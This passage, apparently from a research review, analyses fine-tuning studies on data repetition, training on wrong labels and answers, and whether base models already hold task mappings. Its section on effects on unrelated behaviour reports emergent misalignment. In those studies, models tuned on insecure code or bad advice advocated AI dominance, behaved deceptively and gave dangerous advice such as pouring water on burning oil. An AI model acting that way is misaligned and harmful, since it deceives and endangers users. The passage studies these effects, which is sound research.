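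In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) show how far the confound can mislead. They fine-tuned base models on long worked solutions and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In one experiment, Olmo3-7B learned from solutions written by a larger model. One pass through 6,400 solutions gave an average accuracy of 10.6%. One pass through 25,600 raised this to 13.3%, which looks like a modest benefit from more data. But four passes through the original 6,400, which took the same number of updates, reached 24.1%.

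Repetition also had a large advantage in their main experiment. With 51,200 updates, Olmo3-7B averaged 17% accuracy after one pass through 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600. Further repetition eventually stopped helping, and it harmed the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy peaked at 29% with eight passes and fell to 12% with 128.

Part of the advantage came from learning to finish answers. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% for those trained for 32 epochs. An unfinished solution has no final answer, so a model that finishes 24% of the time can't score above 24%. Ending an answer properly is closer to format than to reasoning, so format can take many repetitions to learn, at least when answers run to thousands of words.

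*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the opposite advice, to add fresh examples and stop at about two epochs. Loss on held-out data was lowest with 15,000 examples and two epochs in five of six comparisons, and four epochs were always worse than the best shorter run. Held-out loss doesn't settle the disagreement, because Kopiczko and colleagues found that accuracy improved with repetition even while that loss rose. However, *Post-Training Science* also reports no benefit from longer training on its practical tests, which included leasing and support tasks. Repetition may matter more for long chains of reasoning than for such tasks. Neither study measured performance on unseen instructions, so neither shows what would happen in Kung and Peng's experiment.

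### A design that holds updates fixed

To repeat Kung and Peng's experiment with the same number of updates throughout, researchers would have to go through the smaller training sets many more times:

| Examples per task | Updates in six epochs | Epochs needed for 28,350 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 354 | 480 |
| 20 | 709 | 240 |
| 50 | 1,772 | 96 |
| 200 | 7,088 | 24 |
| 800 | 28,350 | 6 |

Using the same number of updates removes one confound but introduces another, because a model trained on 10 examples per task sees each one 480 times, while a model trained on 800 sees each one only six times. If the tasks and batch size stay the same, changing the number of examples per task must also change either the number of updates or how often each example is repeated.

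The solution is to run every combination of several example counts and several epoch counts, starting from the base model each time, as Kopiczko and colleagues did. Researchers can then compare runs with equal updates, equal repetition or the same examples. Separate runs matter if the learning rate falls during training, because a copy saved halfway through a long run then isn't equivalent to a finished short run.

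A useful first test would need little compute. Training for 354 updates uses 60 instances per task, which could be 10 examples repeated six times or 60 different examples used once each. If the 60 different examples produced clearly better results on unseen tasks, variety would matter. If they didn't, researchers could extend the run with 10 examples to find out whether further updates alone bring the improvement that Kung and Peng saw at 200 examples per task.

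The tests should cover both new instances of the training tasks and unseen tasks, and use constrained decoding so that format errors don't affect the classification scores. If accuracy keeps rising on the training tasks but stays flat on unseen tasks, the model is using the extra examples to learn mappings that don't transfer. If accuracy stays flat on both from the start, the model either can't learn the mappings or already knew as much about them as it could learn from the examples.

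The grid could also include the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues studied. A training set of 7,560 examples can have 10 from each of 756 tasks, 40 from each of 189 or 120 from each of 63, with the same number of updates per epoch. *ADAPT* (2025) uses a fixed budget for 20 task types from Super-NaturalInstructions, but it adjusts each type's share of the training text and doesn't isolate the number of examples per task.

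The same runs could explain why correct demonstrations had a slight advantage over delusive ones only with 200 or more examples per task. If that advantage also appeared after 480 passes through 10 examples per task, it would have come from longer training, not more varied examples.

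## Training on wrong answers

In Kung and Peng's experiment with delusive examples, the wrong answers were in the prompt and the training targets were correct. When the target itself is wrong, every update makes a false answer more likely. This should do more harm than wrong answers in the prompt, and in some experiments it ruins the model. In other experiments, models improved at mathematics after training only on solutions that ended in the wrong result.

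Training on wrong answers can affect how a model performs both on the task those answers come from and on other tasks, and the two effects may differ. The model might do better on other tasks because it has practised giving short answers, or worse because it has learned to answer wrongly.

### Flipped sentiment labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measures the effect on the trained task. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 Yelp reviews after reversing 20%, 30% or 40% of the "positive" and "negative" labels. In other versions they kept the labels but added typing errors to the reviews, misspelling about a tenth of the words. They then tested every model on the same 1,000 clean reviews, with these accuracies:

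| Model | Not tuned | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.12 | 91.33 | 90.72 | 88.82 | 75.51 | 90.91 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 70.00 | 94.41 | 90.71 | 81.62 | 57.72 | 94.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.13 | 94.12 | 91.62 | 95.12 | 85.13 | 94.11 |

Typing errors lowered accuracy by less than half a point, because the targets still showed which reviews were positive. Flipping labels lowered it much more. With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2 scored 12 points lower than before any tuning.

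Llama-2 still rose from 1.13% to 85.13% after training on the same data, about 90% of the gain it got from clean labels. Its untuned score was so far below chance that it must mostly not have been answering with either of the two labels. A model can learn the answer format from wrong labels as well as from correct ones.

The table is unreliable evidence that the largest model resists wrong labels best, because the effect of the same noise ranged from none to severe across runs. When the researchers repeated the 40% run for Llama-2 with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data, it scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last score is much too low for random guessing between two labels, so that model must have reversed many labels or stopped giving valid ones.

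The flipped labels may not have been random either. In a separate test on GPT-2, the researchers compared random flips with flips on reviews selected for their influence on the model. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 82.3% for random flips and 75.5% for selected ones. The figure in the table matches the result for selected flips, so it probably overstates the harm that the same number of random mistakes would do.

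Results on other tasks were just as uneven. For question answering, the researchers replaced some correct answers with answers to other questions. Replacing 40% of them lowered Qwen2's score for word overlap with the reference from 68.0 to 49.7. Llama-2 started at 85.7 and scored 79.0, 52.2 and 73.9 as the share of wrong answers rose from 20% to 40%. In English-to-French translation, where the wrong targets were unrelated French sentences, Llama-2 lost at most two points.

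### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

A model can learn the right rule from data in which 40% of the labels are wrong, because the other 60% agree with that rule. Suppose that a share ε of the labels in a two-label task are wrong at random. Unless it memorises individual reviews, the lowest average loss a model can reach is

H(ε) = −(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) − ε ln ε

It reaches this loss by giving the true label a probability of 1 − ε. At 40% noise, it would give "negative" a probability of 0.6 for every unhappy review. A model that always outputs its most likely answer, as the models in the noise study did, would then be right every time.

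However, noise greatly weakens the incentive to learn the rule. A model that ignores the review and gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Learning the true rule lowers the loss by the following amounts:

| Share of labels flipped | Lowest loss | Reduction from learning the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 20% | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 30% | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 40% | 0.673 | 0.020 |

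With 40% of labels wrong, the rule is still the best one available, but learning it reduces the loss only 3% as much as it would with clean labels. This may be why accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply. The models could reduce the loss further by memorising individual wrong labels, and they trained on the Yelp reviews three times. The noise study cites earlier evidence that networks learn the clean pattern first and memorise the errors later, in which case stopping training early would help.

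The number of examples of a pattern also matters. If only five training reviews mention cold soup and each label has a 40% chance of being wrong, there is about a 32% chance that most of the five labels are wrong. With 101 such reviews, the chance falls to about 2%. Random errors can therefore mislead a model about rare cases without misleading it about common ones.

If the errors follow a rule, more data doesn't help. Suppose annotators label every review that mentions delivery as "negative". Perhaps only 5% of all labels are wrong, far fewer than in the noise study. But every positive review that mentions delivery is mislabeled, so a model that learns the data perfectly will misclassify all such reviews. The overall share of wrong labels is misleading here because the correct answer has to be the most common label for each kind of input. The noise study also cites a finding that BERT, an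 earlier language model, performed well despite random label errors but much less well with realistic ones, which depend on the input.

Random errors do even less harm when there are many possible answers, because they rarely agree with each other. If a task has k labels and each wrong label is equally likely, the correct label remains the most common as long as

ε < (k − 1) / k

The limit is 50% with two labels and about 98% with the 47 labels of the chatbot task in Kung and Peng's test set.

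*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared random and consistent errors directly. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to every wrong solution that the error-generating program could produce. A model that reproduced the frequencies in the data would score 50%.

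When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. When the errors of each problem type all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, so it had no preference for correct solutions. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer didn't favour correct solutions in either case. One false rule was an exception. It changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the derivation correct, and the correct solution got 55.6% of the probability against it.

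The preference of 59% to 41% is less weak than it looks, because the 41% is spread over about a dozen possible errors per problem. The 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of cases when the only alternative was the error that had appeared in training. Krestnikov rightly warns that this figure exaggerates the model's preference for truth. But when a model's errors are split among many alternatives, someone who sees only its most likely answer is more likely to see the correct one.

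### Mislabelled reviews and other tasks

None of this shows what wrong targets do to tasks outside the training data. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, report that they do no harm at all. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a base model, on Amazon product reviews rated from one to five stars, once with correct labels and once with deliberately wrong ones. They then tested both versions on two other sets of reviews and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

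| Llama 3.2 3B | Flipkart reviews | IMDB reviews | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 63.55 | 51.45 | 9.78 |
| Tuned on correct Amazon labels | 15.85 | 48.65 | 3.34 |
| Tuned on wrong Amazon labels | 16.75 | 48.80 | 4.02 |

The version trained on wrong labels did slightly better on all three. Krishna and colleagues suggest that models can learn the underlying structure of data even when the labels are wrong.

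But neither version had learned anything that helped on these tests, so there was no benefit for wrong labels to remove. IMDB has two labels, each correct for half the reviews, so a score of about 49% is chance. Guessing on 2,000 reviews would give a score with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and the two versions differ by 0.15 points, or three reviews. The difference on GSM8K, about nine problems out of 1,319, could also be luck. Both versions did far worse than the untuned model on Flipkart, where always answering "positive" would score about 81%.

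The baseline is also in doubt. In the same paper's main results, the model tuned on correct Amazon labels scores 69.05% on IMDB, 39.95% on Flipkart and 12.97% on GSM8K. If those are the right baseline figures, wrong labels lower the IMDB score by 20 points, which reverses the finding.

Krishna and colleagues present their work as confirming two earlier studies, one by Min and colleagues and one by Kung and Peng. They describe both as finding that the format of fine-tuning data may matter more than its correctness. But both studies put the wrong labels in prompts, so they would tell us little about training on wrong targets even if the Amazon comparison were sound.

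### Wrong capitals and the retrieval of new facts

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give better evidence that wrong answers can teach something useful. They trained the base model Pythia-410M on 1,000 invented facts in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model could then complete these sentences correctly almost every time. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", as in a list, it never gave the right answer. Four times as much training on the statements didn't help.

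The researchers then added an earlier stage of training on other facts and repeated the training on the 1,000 target facts exactly as before. They tested the model with the list prompt and with "The capital of X:", neither of which had appeared in either stage:

| Earlier training | List prompt | "The capital of X:" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Correct capitals in five phrasings | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
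| Wrong capitals in one phrasing | 63.9% | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| Currencies in two phrasings | 90.0% | 98.7% | 94.4% |

The training data for the third row paired every country with another country's capital. Training on these wrong answers still raised the average from 1.2% to 68.1%, because the model learned how to respond to this kind of request and could apply that skill to facts it learned later.

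Training on wrong capitals gave worse results than training on correct ones, but the 30-point gap does not isolate the effect of the wrong answers. The correct capitals came in five phrasings, including a question and a dialogue, while the wrong ones came only in the form "Capital of X: Y". The two training sets also differed in length. A fair comparison would use the same phrasings and amount of text, and change only which capital goes with which country.

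It is also debatable whether these answers were wrong relative to what the model already knew. The countries and capitals were invented, so a swapped capital contradicted nothing the model had learned before. The experiment shows that a model can learn a way of answering from arbitrary answers, but not that it can be safely trained on claims that contradict what it has already learned.

Jang and colleagues also located this skill's effect in the model's internal state immediately before the answer. They computed the average difference in that state between prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon, using prompts that asked for "the value of" a country and never mentioned capitals. Adding this difference to the state of the model trained only on statements raised its accuracy on the list prompt from 0% to 92.1%. This supports the idea that the skill of responding to a phrasing is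 largely separate from the facts, and so can survive training on wrong ones. Stronger pretraining leaves less of this skill to learn, though. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list prompts correctly after training on statements alone.

### Long solutions that end in the wrong answer

Unlike a one-word label, a worked solution can contain many correct steps and still end in the wrong answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how much such errors matter in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions to mathematics problems, in which another model tries ideas, checks them and backtracks when they fail. They then damaged the solutions in various ways and retrained the model each time. The averages below cover four mathematics tests, including AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems.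 The paper's table gives an average of 56.7 for the model before this fine-tuning, but its scores on the four tests average 54.2.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
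| All reasoning steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 |

Training on traces with wrong final answers produced about three quarters of the gain from training on correct ones. Most of the 3.2-point difference comes from AIME, where the model solved nine problems instead of twelve, so the true difference could be smaller or larger. The wrong traces may also cover harder problems, since the model that generated the traces failed to solve those problems.

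When Li and colleagues shuffled the reasoning steps but left the final solution unchanged, the 12-point gain shrank to about two points. Training on the correct solution alone, without the steps, was worse than no training. A correct final answer was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn mainly from the structure of long reasoning and much less from the content of each step.

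The results with corrupted digits suggest that the content of the training answers matters. The score collapses only when every digit is random, and counting how often each digit is right helps explain why. A random replacement from 0 to 9 matches the original digit a tenth of the time. When 70% of digits are replaced, the correct digit therefore still appears 37% of the time and each of the nine wrong digits only 7% of the time, so the training data still favour the correct one. When all digits are replaced, each appears 10% of the time and the model learns to write numbers at random. This calculation is rough, because the earlier digits from which a model might work out the next one are also corrupted, but it suggests that the 70% condition left enough correct content to learn from.

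In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model solve training problems many times and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models on either the correct or the wrong solutions. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 40% after training on the larger model's wrong solutions, 38% after training on its correct ones, and 29% after training on correct solutions written by people.

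One of the researchers' two explanations is that many of the steps in a wrong solution are sound. When they inspected ten of Gemma's wrong solutions, six had only minor faults, while four of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The model counted the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times and overlooked the six with only one, so it still reached the correct total of nine. A filter that checks only final answers would keep this solution and discard a sound one with an error in the last line.

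The other explanation is that text written by a related model is easier to learn from. When the larger Gemma model paraphrased the human solutions to competition problems, the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B after training on them rose from 17% to 20%. Familiar style can't be the whole explanation, however. Chandra and colleagues also had the larger model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Before training, Gemma-2-2B found these about as easy to predict as the correct ones. Mixing them with correct solutions gave the following results on competition problems:

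| Share of completely flawed solutions | Accuracy of Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The untuned model scored 12% without examples in its prompt, so training entirely on flawed solutions made it worse. Training on ordinary wrong solutions gave 19%, about the same as training on a mixture in which a quarter are completely flawed. This fits the view that wrong solutions are useful for training because parts of them are correct.

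Training on correct solutions also worked clearly better on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% with wrong ones. Arithmetic that misses the target may contain little that helps with the next puzzle, whereas a failed solution to a word problem may still set up the right equation.

In *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 after training on all 1,000 collected traces and 43.3% after training on only the 421 with correct answers. This looks even more favourable to wrong answers, but the filtered set was less than half the size, and filtering had removed many of the long attempts at hard problems. Both versions also scored below the untuned model, which reached 73.3%. Part of that loss may come from shorter reasoning, which the training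 was meant to produce.

### Effects on unrelated behaviour

Wrong training answers can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to its training task. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 to write insecure code without warning the user. On unrelated prompts, the models then advocated AI dominance, gave unsafe advice and behaved deceptively. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where narrow training on wrong or harmful answers leads to harmful behaviour in other areas.

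Training on wrong answers about subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effects of training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in one of eight domains, such as health, car maintenance or mathematics. Each domain had 6,000 questions, with answers that were either obviously or subtly wrong. Every set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), fewer than 5% of the answers from OLMo 3 7B, a smaller open model, were misaligned before training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, and more than 40% were afterwards.

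Ouyang and colleagues asked how much wrong data it takes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time, mixing correct and wrong answers in five proportions. For finance, the models gave the following shares of harmful answers:

| Wrong answers in training | Finance questions, after obviously wrong data | Unrelated questions, after obviously wrong data | Unrelated questions, after subtly wrong data |
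|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 22.5% | 38.9% |
| 75% | 51% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Harmful answers to unrelated questions appeared only when at least three quarters of the training answers were wrong, so these figures don't support the paper's warning of a dramatic loss of safety when only 10% of the data are wrong. At 10% wrong data, the proportion of finance answers rated "excellent" did fall from 89% to 16%, but the researchers used the untuned model to represent 100% correct data. They had no model tuned only on correct answers, so the drop could come from fine-tuning on shorter or plainer answers rather than from the errors.

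The table also shows that training on wrong data can make a model's answers worse in the trained domain without making its answers to unrelated questions harmful. With half the data wrong, the model still gave harmful answers to a tenth of finance questions but to none of the unrelated ones. With 90% wrong code in training, 49% of the model's programming answers were poor or dangerous, but none of its answers to the unrelated questions were harmful. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Betley and colleagues, unless the remaining 10% of correct code was enough to prevent the effect or the wrong code was less clearly harmful.

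Some of what these tests count as misalignment may be bad advice spreading to new topics. In response to a question unrelated to finance, a finance model trained on data that was 90% wrong recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil. That could injure someone, but we would also expect it from a model that has learned to give wrong advice in general. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, the rate of misaligned answers was usually highest on questions about safety and harm, which are closest to the training data. The rate also rose, though by less, on questions about the model's persona and worldview, so the spread of bad advice does not explain all of the misalignment.

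Harmless errors, such as wrong sums, can also cause misalignment, so harmful content in the training data can't be the only cause. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports on models trained on answers to arithmetic, trivia, sports and cooking questions that were wrong to different degrees. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics and more than 60% after training on the most wrong dataset.

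This seems to conflict with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. But a subtle error in advice can be serious, whereas a sum that is off by one is both hard to notice and unimportant. One of the models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on subtly wrong health answers told a user with a drooping eyelid that it was probably muscle fatigue and that a visit to the doctor could wait. The answer sounds informed, but it could delay the diagnosis of a neurological disorder.

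### Why the same kind of error can help or harm

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much of the target is wrong. The training loss covers every token of the target. When the target is a single label, a wrong one corrupts everything except the format. If a solution is 5,000 tokens long and its final answer takes up five, a wrong final answer affects only 0.1% of what the model trains on. A change that small would be unlikely to undo the effect of the rest. The completely flawed solutions in *Shape of Thought* are more comparable to a wrong label, and training on them did as much harm as one would expect.

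The effect of wrong answers also depends on whether the errors share a pattern that a model can learn. Randomly flipped Yelp labels share none, so the best a model can do is learn the true rule and apply it with less confidence. Thousands of pieces of bad advice differ in their details, but they all fit the rule "give a bad answer". That rule may be easier to learn than thousands of separate falsehoods, and it applies to any question. This would explain why training on bad advice affects answers to so many other questions, and why mixing in correct answers prevents this, since the rule then no longer fits the data. This is only a hypothesis, but it can be tested. It predicts that training on answers that are all wrong in the same narrow way, such as sums that are always ten too large, should affect other questions less than training on answers that have nothing in common except being wrong.

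Finally, wrong answers look harmless when a test doesn't depend on what they corrupted. The capitals experiment tested whether the model could respond to a new phrasing, which examples can demonstrate even when the capitals are wrong. If the model had been asked for the capitals in the wrong set, it would presumably have given the wrong ones. Wrong targets also change a model less when they match the answers it already tends to give. Chandra and colleagues cite work in which models' reasoning improved even when reinforcement learning gave them incorrect rewards.

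None of these studies tuned a model on hundreds of tasks with wrong targets and then tested it on unseen ones, which is the test the argument about instruction tuning requires. Researchers could do this with Kung and Peng's setup by replacing each classification target with a random choice from the task's permitted answers. The original model scored 52% on unseen classification tasks after training on 200 examples per task, and guessing scores 42.65%. If a model trained on random targets also reached 52%, correct answers would have contributed nothing beyond the format.

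A score of 43% would be harder to interpret. The model might have needed correct targets to learn to choose between answers, or random targets might have destroyed an ability it already had, as the flipped labels apparently did to Qwen2. Running the test with one, ten and 200 examples per task would help, because a score that rose as the model learned the format and then fell back to chance would suggest that the training had destroyed the ability. In a separate test with the labels of every two-label training task reversed, a score well below chance on unseen two-label tasks would mean the model had learned to work out the right answer and give the other one.

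## Whether the mapping was there before tuning

If a model tuned on random targets still chose well between the permitted answers of an unseen task, that ability would have to come from pretraining. This suggests that the base model may already have the mapping, and that tuning may only make the model use it when asked, rather than teach it the mapping or a shortcut.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues called a broad version of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. They had found that about 1,000 examples could make a base model follow instructions well. They claimed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). On this view, later training, which they call alignment, mainly teaches the model which formats to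 use with people.

The hypothesis is easy to confuse with the claim that tuned models rely on shortcuts. Both imply that tuning teaches little beyond form, and both can explain why models cope with cut-down definitions, few examples per task or reasoning traces with wrong answers. But a model that relies on a shortcut goes wrong when the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, whereas a model with the mapping from pretraining applies the rule itself. The accounts also differ on how well each model should choose when constrained decoding holds it to the permitted answers:

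| Account | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning teaches the mapping | Near chance | Well above chance |
| Tuning teaches a shortcut | Near chance | Above chance only where the shortcut works |
| Pretraining supplied the mapping | Well above chance, given a suitable prompt | About the same as the base model |

Whether a base model already has the mapping may vary by task. Its training data includes many reviews and people's reactions to them, but is much less likely to include the rule, from one of Kung and Peng's test tasks, that the label "REFERENCE" takes priority over "YEAR" or "AGE".

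### Correct answers that a model does not expect

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, tested whether tuning works better when the training targets agree with what a model already believes. They put multiple-choice questions from medicine, history, engineering and jurisprudence to a base model, with a few demonstrations in the prompt, and treated its answers as its existing beliefs. They then built three training sets of equal size:

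- the harmonious set, with questions that the base model answered correctly and their correct answers;
- the incompatible set, with questions that the base model answered wrongly and their correct answers;
- the self-aligning set, with the same questions as the incompatible set but the base model's own wrong answers as targets.

To keep training stable, they added an explanation to each answer and mixed in an equal amount of general instruction data. They did this for three sizes of Llama-2 and for Mistral-7B. They tested the tuned models on held-out questions from the same source, on MMLU questions from the same domain and on MMLU questions from other domains. On the held-out medical questions, the accuracies were:

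| Base model | Harmonious | Incompatible | Self-aligning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40.22 | 28.45 | 37.00 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.83 | 36.05 | 34.41 |
| Llama-2-70B | 47.95 | 42.54 | 46.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.80 | 34.68 | 35.02 |

Harmonious data gave the best results in nearly every test. But harmonious questions are also easier, since the base model could answer them, and easier questions might make better training data regardless of the model's prior answers. The incompatible and self-aligning sets contain identical questions, so difficulty can't explain a difference in results between them.

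In 45 of 48 comparisons, models tuned on wrong answers that matched their own answers before tuning outscored models tuned on correct answers that didn't. The average advantage was 5.25 points on held-out questions, 9.78 on MMLU questions from the same domain and 6.97 on MMLU questions from other domains. One of the three exceptions is Llama-2-13B on medicine, shown in the table. The others are Llama-2-7B on held-out jurisprudence questions (33.20 against 34.00) and on MMLU engineering questions (26.21 against 31.03). The jurisprudence gap is two questions out of 250, and both engineering scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so none of the exceptions is strong evidence against the pattern.

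Ren and colleagues conclude that tuning works mainly by connecting instructions to knowledge the model already has, and that trying to add new knowledge this way often does damage. The first conclusion fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, because training on a target answer the model already favours can teach the form of an answer without changing the model's stored knowledge.

However, the incompatible set is unusual even though its answers are correct, because the base model's first choice is wrong on every question. A model can reduce its loss on such data by learning to avoid its first choice, which would make it miss questions it used to get right. Ordinary training data don't have this problem, since the base model already answers some of those questions correctly. The set may also have an unusually high rate of answer-key errors, because a wrong key makes a correct answer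 look wrong. Training on unsorted questions with correct answers would show how much of the damage comes from the sorting.

Two further experiments by Ren and colleagues fit either explanation. In one, they had GPT-3.5 write out the knowledge needed for each incompatible question and added it to the prompt. Average scores rose by 4 to 9.5 points, depending on the model. With this knowledge added, the correct answer followed from the prompt, so training was less likely to change the model's beliefs or teach it to reject its first choice. In the other experiment, they mixed incompatible and self-aligning data in various proportions. Models tuned on a mixture, where the first choice is sometimes right, usually did better than models tuned on either kind of data alone.

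They argue that the key factor is how well a tuned model preserves the base model's ranking of the options. Across 96 tuned models, better preservation correlated with higher scores, strongly for Mistral-7B (about 0.8) but not significantly for Llama-2-7B. This doesn't show that preserving the ranking raises scores, because any damage to a knowledgeable model will both change its rankings and lower its scores. The argument is also hard to reconcile with another of their measurements. Self-aligning training moved the two smaller Llama models' probabilities further from the base model's than incompatible training did, although self-aligning training generally gave better scores.

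### Tuning on replies without requests

Ren and colleagues' experiment is mostly about facts. A base model might have learned many facts without learning that a request calls for a reply. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether pretraining also teaches the link between requests and replies. They deleted the requests from 1,030 request-reply pairs and tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on the replies alone. This trains the model to make good replies more likely in general, p(y), but not to match a reply to a request, p(y | x).

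They then had an AI judge compare each model's answers with those of the same base model tuned on the full pairs, with a correction for length. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The table also includes models that Hewitt and colleagues tuned on a single narrow task, and one that they adapted with three hand-written rules:

| Adaptation | Llama-2-7B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate |
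|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Replies only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

A model that had learned only what good replies look like might answer a request for a tiramisu recipe with good advice about houseplants, and would seldom win comparisons with other models. Models tuned on replies alone win more often than that, so they must have learned most of the link between requests and replies in pretraining.

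Hewitt and colleagues tested two other ways that tuning could have taught the models the link. The prompt's tags named a user and an assistant, which might have given the model a cue about what to do, but with the neutral tags "A" and "B" Llama still won 41.8% of the time. Some replies also began by restating the request. The researchers used GPT-4 to find 99 of these and rewrite them without the restatement, and OLMo's win rate hardly changed (43.3%).

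The untuned models could also match replies to requests to some extent. Given a request, untuned Llama assigned a higher probability to its real reply than to a reply from another pair 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. This is a fairly easy test, since a reply that mentions mascarpone is more likely after a question about tiramisu even if it's a bad reply. But the result suggests why base models respond so erratically. They can rank the real reply above one from another pair and still assign a higher probability to text that isn't a reply at all, such as a further question.

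The results of single-task tuning are more surprising, because the training replies have the wrong form for most requests. When asked how the US states got their names, the model tuned on poems gave an explanation in prose. The model tuned on mathematics also answered general requests, but tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as its training solutions did. The exception was the model tuned on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game, perhaps because so many games open with the same few moves. Narrow tuning can therefore teach a model to ignore the request, as a shortcut account would predict, but it mostly didn't in four of the five cases.

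The three rules adjust the base model's probability for each possible next word w after the text x so far:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule makes the reply steadily more likely to end as it gets longer. Another divides the odds of every word already used in the reply by about 4.5. The last changes the odds of 15 items by fixed amounts. For example, it makes "I" and "should" much less likely, because the base model often used them to refuse requests. None of the rules depends on the content of the request, yet together they raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one of them lowered it to between 10% and 16%.

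All this is good evidence that base models can already match ordinary requests with suitable replies, but it is weaker evidence about unusual tasks. Recipes and explanations of place names are common online, often below a question or a title, while requests for a middle that makes a story incoherent are rare. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining, but there is no such assurance for Llama. Because the two base models gave similar results, hidden instruction data is a less likely explanation.

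### The shortest program that reaches a score

If three rules can do so much, it is natural to ask how much information a base model lacks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn this into a measurement. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the task's complexity as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program must contain everything specific to the task, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The model itself and standard software libraries don't count towards its length. If a very short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task was already in the model.

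Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs of three kinds and reported the best they found. Some programs add a prompt, some contain examples and tune the model on them before answering, and the rest contain a small set of extra weights. The researchers used the model to compress text, so text the model expects takes fewer bits. A passage the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a passage with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

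The untuned models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%. Answers on this test are numbers, so a model can't get 72% of them right by picking from a short list of labels. 545 bytes is also far too little to teach a model to read word problems and do arithmetic. So neither the shortcut account nor the idea that tuning teaches the mapping explains most of the score.

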